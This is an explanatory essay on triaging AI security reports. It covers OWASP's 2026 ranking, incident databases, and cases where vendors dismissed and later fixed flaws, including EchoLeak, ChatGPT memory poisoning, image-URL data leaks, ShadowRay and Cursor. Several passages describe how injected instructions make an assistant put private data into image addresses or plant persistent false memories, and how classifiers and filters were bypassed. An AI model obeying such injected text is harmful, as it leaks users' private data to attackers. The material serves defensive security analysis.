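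Attackers can also repurpose techniques from AI research. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a high-volume phishing campaign that used invisible characters, a trick made popular by research on prompt injection. Researchers had used the characters to hide instructions from people while AI models could still read them. The phishers put the characters inside words such as "funding" so that ordinary mail filters would not recognise the words. The phishers who blurred logos in 2022 were also trying to fool an ordinary filter.

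### What incident collections contain

Triage teams often check public collections to see whether an attack has happened before. Each collection has its own entry requirements, so a missing entry can mean different things in different collections.

The AI Incident Database includes failures that involved no attacker, and it depends on someone noticing the harm and publishing a report. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. Some of its case studies are real incidents, while others are exercises in which researchers tried out an attack. Anyone who counts every case study as a real attack will count some research twice, once as a paper and once as an incident.

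The US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities has a stricter test, since it lists only flaws that attackers have used. Those flaws must also have CVE identifiers, so the catalogue can include a flaw in the software around a model, the kind of weakness attackers used in the ShadowRay campaign, but not a jailbreak or injection technique that never received an identifier. An entry is a strong reason for a team to act, but the absence of jailbreaks isn't evidence that nobody uses them.

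### OWASP's attempt to combine votes and records

On 3 August 2026, OWASP published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a widely used ranking of security risks (OWASP, 2026). Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but this one also used records of past problems. OWASP's announcement mentions "thousands of real-world incidents". According to ReversingLabs' account, which includes comments from the project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automatic classifiers assigned categories to the 6,639 records that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the records for one quarter, so that one unusual year could not overturn the experts' judgement.

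| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Records | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | High | High | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (an AI system with too much power to act) | High | High | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

The records most clearly raised the ranking of misinformation, which had the widest gap between the practitioners' vote and the data, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Excessive agency rose further, but the practitioners also rated it highly, so it might have risen without the records. Unbounded consumption, in which someone runs up huge computing costs, rose from tenth to sixth.

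Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection stayed first, although the records alone would have left it off the list. This would be odd if OWASP averaged the two rankings. A risk ranked first in the vote and eleventh in the records would get 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, which is worse than the 2 for a risk ranked second in both. OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, perhaps scores that put prompt injection far ahead in the vote. Readers therefore can't tell from the 75% to 25% split how much the records could change the list.

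OWASP's explanation for the low count is that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be part of the reason, but there would also be few records if attackers seldom used prompt injection or victims failed to recognise it. Classification may also have lowered the count, because prompt injection is a method and disclosure is a result, so a leak caused by an injection could reasonably go in either category. OWASP's explanation is also hard to test, because if a low count is taken as evidence that defences are working and a high count as evidence of great danger, no count could lower the ranking.

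The word "incident" can also mislead. A record in a vulnerability database shows that someone found a flaw, but attackers never use most flaws. The AI-harm records show real harm but often no attacker. A chatbot that confidently gives wrong advice, for example, belongs under misinformation. That is a serious problem for the company that runs it, but it doesn't help a security team decide which attack to fix first. OWASP's ranking is a reasonable guide to where an organisation should spend money on AI risks in general, but the quarter of it based on records is weaker evidence of what attackers do than its size suggests.

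### What a low count can mean

None of these sources shows prompt injection causing harm on a large scale. How reassuring that is depends on how likely anyone would have been to notice. Suppose a company would notice one in ten successful attacks on its mail assistant. After 28 such attacks, there would still be about a 5% chance that it had noticed none. If it would notice only one in 100, the chance would be the same after nearly 300 attacks. A company that keeps no record of what its assistant sends could not conclude anything from a year in which it noticed no attacks.

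Web searches have a related gap. They can find the attacker's text but not the harm, which occurs in the victim's account, where only the victim or the company running the assistant can see it. The same people rarely have both kinds of evidence, so researchers can count injections without knowing whether any has led to money being stolen from someone's bank account.

Counts may also be low because there was little to attack. Until recently, most products built on language models could only answer questions. Google notes that AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably even after an attacker had misled them, so attackers gained little from trying. It expects more and better attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. The web had fewer useful targets in October 2025 than it has now, so a triage team should give a count from that month less weight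 each time its own product can do something new, such as make payments.

This argument has limits, because it could justify any amount of worry about any attack. It is convincing when something specific has changed. For example, if the mail assistant gains the ability to send money, its past record provides little evidence about payment fraud. If the product and its users have stayed the same for two years and good monitoring has found nothing, the team can reasonably move the attack down its list.

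A company can test how well its monitoring works. The mail assistant's team could send harmless test injections to its own accounts and count how many the monitoring catches. If the monitoring catches nine out of ten, and a year of real traffic produces no alarms, the team has good evidence that attacks similar to the tests are rare. The team will still know little about attacks that look different, so it has to update the tests as researchers and attackers find new methods.

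## Reports that were dismissed and later proved serious

A team that dismisses a report usually learns only later whether the decision was right, when the product changes or someone attacks it. In a few cases, researchers and vendors have published enough for outsiders to follow a dismissal from the first report to its reversal. Researchers demonstrated the harm in most of these cases, but attackers caused it in one, which involved a flaw in the Ray framework.

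### Leaks through images

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They built mock applications on OpenAI's models and showed that a planted email could make an assistant send the attacker's text to the user's contacts. A planted instruction could also enter the assistant's memory and take effect again in a later session. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but conceded that it was a "grey area" whether this was a new vulnerability, because people already knew that prompts could steer a model. They did not measure success rates and had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that most resembled their mock email client.

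On 9 April 2023 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak a conversation through an image. When a chatbot's answer contains an image from the web, the user's browser requests it from the server that hosts it, without the user clicking anything. Injected text can make the model put private information into the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the attacker can then read that information in the server's log. OpenAI decided not to fix the problem, according to the blog's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*.

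OpenAI didn't publish its reasons, but a low priority was easier to defend then than it would be now. Five days after Rehberger's report, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) publicised a version of the attack by Roman Samoilenko that relied on the user copying text from the attacker's website and pasting it into ChatGPT. If an attacker needs that much help and the chat contains little of value, few people will lose anything. Microsoft still took the same problem seriously in Bing Chat, and in May 2023 it changed a browser security setting to stop the chatbot's answers from loading such images.

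OpenAI then added plugins, web browsing and customised versions of ChatGPT, which gave attackers more ways to inject text and more data to steal. In September 2023 Rehberger showed that injected text could make ChatGPT save a whole conversation through a plugin and then leak the address of the saved copy through an image. OpenAI began checking image addresses in December 2023, eight months after the first report. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the check as a step in the right direction, but the check covered only the web version and still let some data through.

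Microsoft's early fix for Bing Chat didn't protect its other products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user had to click. A later attack, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), did not require a click.

Researchers at Aim Security developed EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who can send an email to an employee but cannot query Copilot or see its answers. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions hidden in the email and puts confidential details into an image address. The attack got past a classifier for prompt injections,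 a filter that removed outside links and a restriction on where images could come from. It evaded the image restriction by sending the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. Any one of the three defences could have stopped the automatic leak if it had held.

Microsoft did not dismiss the EchoLeak report. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after hearing of it, and found no evidence that attackers had used it. Reddy and Gujral overstate how much EchoLeak differs from earlier work when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. Only researchers are known to have carried out EchoLeak, and Rehberger had already demonstrated leaks from ChatGPT, also a production system. EchoLeak was new because it could reach a company's internal files without any mistake by an employee.

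Even after the fix, the flaw's official severity scores differed. Microsoft gave it 9.3 and NVD gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Both records describe an attack that needs no user interaction, so the two organisations probably disagreed about whether the harm crossed into another system, as the mail assistant's analysts did.

A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a victim's employer could have monitored its own network closely without detecting the theft. There was no evidence of a campaign against real users, but that is less reassuring than it would be for an attack that leaves traces on the victim's computer.

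OpenAI strengthened its checks around August 2025, more than two years after the first report. ChatGPT can now freely open addresses that OpenAI's web crawler has seen, but treats addresses newly composed by the model as unsafe. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls this a significant improvement, although an attacker might still leak small amounts of data by making the model open several known addresses whose order encodes the data.

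### A false memory in ChatGPT

In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a malicious website or document could plant false memories in ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI closed the report as "a model safety issue, not a security concern", in the words of Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

Dismissing the first report was understandable given what it demonstrated. A false memory could mislead the user, but no data had left the account. An analyst using Microsoft's bug bar for AI could have made the same decision.

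In June, Rehberger combined the false memory with the image leak. OpenAI was checking image addresses in the web version of ChatGPT but not in the new macOS app. He planted a memory telling ChatGPT to add an invisible image to its answers, with the conversation in the image's address. After one visit to a malicious page, the app sent the attacker's server everything the user typed and every reply from ChatGPT, including in new conversations. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, four months after the report it had closed and three months after the full demonstration. Rehberger reported no victims.

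The fix stopped the app from sending data out through images, but websites could still plant memories. OpenAI had changed its mind about the leak but still did not accept that the false memory was itself a vulnerability. This position is defensible because an attacker gains much less from a stored instruction if no data can leave. But it means the memory is safe only if every version of the product blocks every way for data to leave.

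Rehberger reported several ways around the address check in October 2024. He later showed that an attacker could steal past conversations as well as future ones, according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reported seven more vulnerabilities and attack techniques, including ways to make an attack persist and to extract private information from users' ChatGPT memories.

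### The same leak in a log viewer

A report of an image leak was also misjudged at triage in late 2025, long after the technique had become well known. On 17 November the security company PromptArmor reported a flaw in OpenAI's log viewer, the page where developers read logs of their applications' conversations. Its demonstration used a mock banking application that checks customers' identities. An attacker plants text on a website that the application consults, which makes the model respond with an image address containing a customer's passport and financial details. The application detects and blocks the malicious response. When a developer opens the log to find out what happened, the viewer loads the image, which sends the data to the attacker.

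PromptArmor reported a flaw in one of OpenAI's own pages, but its demonstration began in a third-party application, which may have made the report hard to classify. According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, PromptArmor supplied step-by-step instructions and answered several rounds of questions before the report was closed as "Not applicable" on 4 December. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI reopened the report on 22 January 2026, confirmed the flaw and began work on a fix.

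OpenAI said it had never seen the report because staff at its bounty platform, Bugcrowd, had triaged it. The 66 days between submission and reopening are therefore little evidence of how OpenAI's own engineers would have judged the flaw. The delay suggests that a company that lets a contractor make the first decision needs to check some of the rejections. PromptArmor is fairly sympathetic to the people who rejected the report, and points out that prompt injections often fit badly into existing categories of vulnerability.

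### Ray and the ShadowRay attacks

Ray is an open-source framework for spreading AI and other Python workloads across clusters of computers. In late 2023 its developer, Anyscale, responded to five reported vulnerabilities. It fixed four in version 2.8.1 but disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which let anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard over the network run code on the cluster without permission by submitting a job. The National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, and attackers exploited it.

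Anyscale called the reported flaw in Ray "an expected behavior and a product feature", according to VentureBeat. The catalogue entry reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* also gives the company's position that Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". This argument is coherent, because Ray exists to run code that its users submit, and many internal company tools rely on the network to block outsiders.

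Many users had put Ray on the open internet anyway. According to SecurityWeek, attackers had been exploiting the missing check since at least September 2023, two months before the public disclosure. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, reported thousands of compromised servers, while SecurityWeek, covering the same research, reported hundreds of hacked clusters. The figures may be compatible, since one cluster can contain many servers.

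Anyscale, which develops the Ray framework, said it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget. That could easily have been true while the attacks were going on, because users run Ray on their own machines and have no particular reason to tell Anyscale if they find a cryptocurrency miner there.

A fix in November 2023 would have come too late for the first victims, but it could have protected many of the later ones. The dispute also made the flaw harder to notice, because most static scanning tools did not alert users to disputed entries. Development teams that relied on those tools might never have heard of it. Oligo Security calls the result a "shadow vulnerability". An analyst may mark a flaw as disputed only to record a disagreement, but the label can also prevent other people's software from reporting the flaw.

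A later campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, turned exposed clusters into a self-spreading network that mined cryptocurrency. BeyondMachines reports that the attackers also stole data and login details and used the clusters to flood other systems with traffic. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* puts the number of exposed Ray servers above 230,000, though attackers may have broken into far fewer.

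Anyscale maintained its objection, but over time it offered users a tool to check whether their clusters are open to the internet and said it planned to add authentication. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022*, the official record, is still tagged "disputed" but now links to Ray's documentation on token authentication, which requires users to prove that they are allowed in.

### A malicious folder in Cursor

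In 2026 the makers of Cursor, an AI code editor, also argued that customers were responsible for a reported flaw. The security company Mindgard had found in December 2025 that opening a folder in Cursor on Windows could run a malicious program. Cursor looked for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, in several places, including the opened folder. If an attacker had put a program with Git's name in that folder, Cursor ran it without a warning. This was an ordinary software flaw that didn't involve a language model, and makers of other developer tools had fixed similar ones before.

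Mindgard's resubmitted report was closed within a day as "informative" and out of scope, according to The Hacker News (2026). After Mindgard objected, the bounty platform HackerOne reopened it, reproduced the flaw and confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had received the report. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April and got no answer. Meanwhile, Cursor published and fixed a different Git-related flaw that another research team had reported, so its process evidently worked for some reports.

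On 14 July Mindgard published the details in *Cursor 0day*, although no fix was available. Cursor then explained in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) that customers decide which code to bring into their environment, and that problems which depend on malicious content already being there "generally fall outside the scope of our bug bounty program". It added that the flaw affected only Windows and that customers could switch on a restricted mode for untrusted folders. It also took responsibility for not replying to Mindgard in good time.

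Mindgard answers in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that developers open unfamiliar code every day to inspect it. Cursor's restricted mode was off by default, and turning it on disabled the AI features people use Cursor for. Mindgard sells security services and benefits from attention to its findings, but this argument doesn't depend on trusting Mindgard, because programmers routinely review strangers' code and can't make an informed decision to run a program that the editor starts without telling them.

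In August, about eight months after the first report, Cursor changed the editor so that it no longer looks for Git in the opened folder. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* lists the flaw with a CVSS score of 8.8. Mindgard counted nearly 200 releases of Cursor between its report and its July article. Neither company's statement describes an attack on a real user, so this is another case of demonstrated harm. Cursor never conceded that the report belonged in its bounty programme, and it seems to have left the flaw unfixed for several months for that reason.

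### Refusals that remain disputed

Vendors have rejected other reports about AI agents, and there is no clear sign that those rejections were wrong. Three of these reports, all from 2026, concern Anthropic. In one, from February, the security company LayerX said that a calendar event containing malicious instructions could lead Claude's desktop extensions to run code on the user's computer. LayerX gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10 in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

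The second dispute is over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to tools. OX Security reported that software built with the official MCP development kits could let attackers run commands on a server. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that Anthropic told the researchers the behaviour was "expected". Anthropic maintained that the default was secure and that developers were responsible for cleaning the input they pass on. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* counts more than ten critical or high-severity CVE entries in other companies' products, all from this one cause.

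Those entries can support either side. Anthropic could point out that each affected product had failed to check its inputs, which Anthropic had said was the developers' responsibility. OX Security could reply that when so many developers make the same mistake, changing the shared component would be more effective than correcting every product. The figures in the title measure possible reach. OX Security reports far fewer exposed servers, just over 7,000, and ran commands on six live platforms.

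In the third case, Utevsky, of the security company Adversa AI, showed that a folder's settings could make Claude Code run an attacker's program after the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic treats that agreement as consent to everything in the project's configuration. This argument is stronger than Cursor's, since Claude Code at least prompts the user. The argument is weaker for another version of Utevsky's demonstration, where the tool runs in an automated build system and nobody is present to respond.

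These three refusals are not necessarily errors just because they sound like Anyscale's. The researchers called their findings severe and the vendor called them intended behaviour, but neither description shows how many users will be harmed. Data on how people actually install these tools and whether attackers target them would be better evidence.

### Which assumptions failed

The vendors seldom explained their reasoning in full, so some of the assumptions below are inferences from the product and later changes. The right-hand column gives a question a team could have investigated when the report arrived.

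| Case | Assumption that failed | A question that would have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Images in ChatGPT | Access: attackers will rarely get text into a chat or find much there to steal | What will the chatbot be able to read after the next few releases? |
| Copilot before EchoLeak | User interaction: the victim must click a link | Does the product load anything by itself? |
| ChatGPT's memory | Persistence: a false memory only changes answers | What could a stored instruction do if combined with a known leak? |
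| OpenAI's log viewer | Deployment: an answer that the application blocks is harmless | Where else does somebody view the same answer? |
| Ray | Deployment: users keep it on a private network | How many installations can a stranger reach? |
| Cursor | Ownership: whoever opens a folder is responsible for its contents | Do users open folders in order to decide whether to trust them? |

Answering most of these questions required no new attack research. Anyscale could have scanned the internet for open Ray dashboards, and Cursor could have asked its own developers how often they open code from strangers. The first is harder to answer because the security team has to know what the product team is planning.

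Some of the assumptions were reasonable when the vendor made them but later became false. A company can prepare for this by recording the fact each dismissal depends on. For the mail assistant, an analyst might write "closed because the assistant cannot load images from outside addresses". If an engineer later proposes adding image loading, a search for that phrase will find the old report. Without the note, somebody would have to reread every closed report before each release, which nobody would do in practice.

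In the memory case, someone also had to consider two findings together. A team with 200 closed reports has 19,900 possible pairs, too many to examine. If the team has labelled 20 reports as ways to plant a lasting instruction and 10 as ways to get data out, only 200 pairs combine the two types. The team could quickly rule out many of those because the findings affect different products. Rehberger's combination would have been among the remaining pairs if OpenAI had kept a labelled list like this that included "safety" reports.

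### Why the cases give no error rate

These cases don't establish that companies often dismiss serious reports, because a rejected report is more likely to become public if it later proves serious. The researcher then has a good reason to write about it, and journalists have a good reason to cover it. Hardly anyone publishes an article about a rejected report that caused no trouble, such as one about an altered traffic sign that the manufacturer's cars read correctly.

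The size of this selection effect depends on three numbers. Let *r* be the share of dismissed reports that later prove serious. Let *s* be the chance that somebody publishes a serious one, and *h* the chance that somebody publishes a harmless one. The share of published cases that are serious is then:

published share = *r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *h*)

With invented but plausible values, the formula gives these results:

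| Dismissed reports that prove serious (*r*) | Serious ones published (*s*) | Harmless ones published (*h*) | Published cases that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 90% |

Someone who reads only the published cases can't tell the triage teams in the last two rows apart, although the team in the third row makes ten times as many mistakes per dismissed report. Collecting more published cases doesn't help, because they are selected in the same way.

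Some dismissals of serious flaws also never become public, which has the opposite effect. Researchers may have signed confidentiality agreements or given up after the first rejection. A vendor may quietly fix a flaw while working on something else. Even accepted reports can leave little public record. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes an October 2025 report to Anthropic about an attack on one of its agents. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, raised its score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the researcher $100. It updated its documentation but published no advisory and assigned no CVE identifier. GitHub initially dismissed the same researcher's finding about its Copilot agent as a "known issue". Outsiders know about these decisions mainly because he spoke publicly about them.

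The published cases are therefore good evidence of how triage goes wrong, and a team can use them to improve its triage questions. But they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, and the true rate could be higher or lower than they suggest. The survey of disclosure policies by Piao and colleagues doesn't provide that rate either, because it covers what companies say they will accept, not what happened to the reports they rejected.

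### Data that would give the rate

To measure how often it wrongly dismisses reports, a company would start with every report it closed without a fix in a fixed period, such as one year. It would record the date of each closure, the reason and the assumption behind that reason. It would then track each report for the same length of time, perhaps two years, and note whether it reopened the report, fixed the problem under another name, received the same report from someone else or saw attackers use the method. Equal follow-up matters because evidence that a dismissal was wrong may not have emerged yet for a report closed last month. OpenAI took eight months to act on the image leak, so a study with only six months of follow-up would have counted that dismissal as correct.

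A company that counted only reopened reports would miss some of the serious ones it had dismissed. Mindgard got its report reopened by objecting, and PromptArmor by publishing its findings. An equally serious report from a less persistent researcher would have stayed closed, and the count would not have included it. To find such cases, the company would also need independent analysts to re-examine a random sample of closed reports without knowing what the first analyst decided.

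If a company re-examines 300 dismissed reports and finds that six were serious, the estimated error rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between about 0.7% and 4.3%. If it finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At four hours per report, the review would take 1,200 hours, more than half a year of work for one engineer. Few companies would do this often, but even one such study would be far more informative than another collection of famous mistakes.

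The error rate would depend heavily on which reports are counted. Suppose a company closes 1,000 reports, 900 of which describe flaws that don't exist, and ten of the other 100 prove serious. Its error rate is 1% of all closed reports but 10% of the real findings. A flood of invented reports written by AI could lower the first figure without any improvement in the team's judgement. The company should therefore publish separate rates for reports it couldn't reproduce, reports it considered out of scope and reports of behaviour it considered intended. The cases above suggest taking larger samples from the last two groups.

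A study would also have to count the time teams spend on accepted reports that turn out not to matter. A team could avoid every mistaken dismissal by accepting everything, but it would then take so long to reach the urgent reports that attackers might exploit those flaws first. Bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd already hold records of accepted and dismissed reports for many companies. They could publish totals showing why reports were closed and what happened later, without revealing the details of any flaw.
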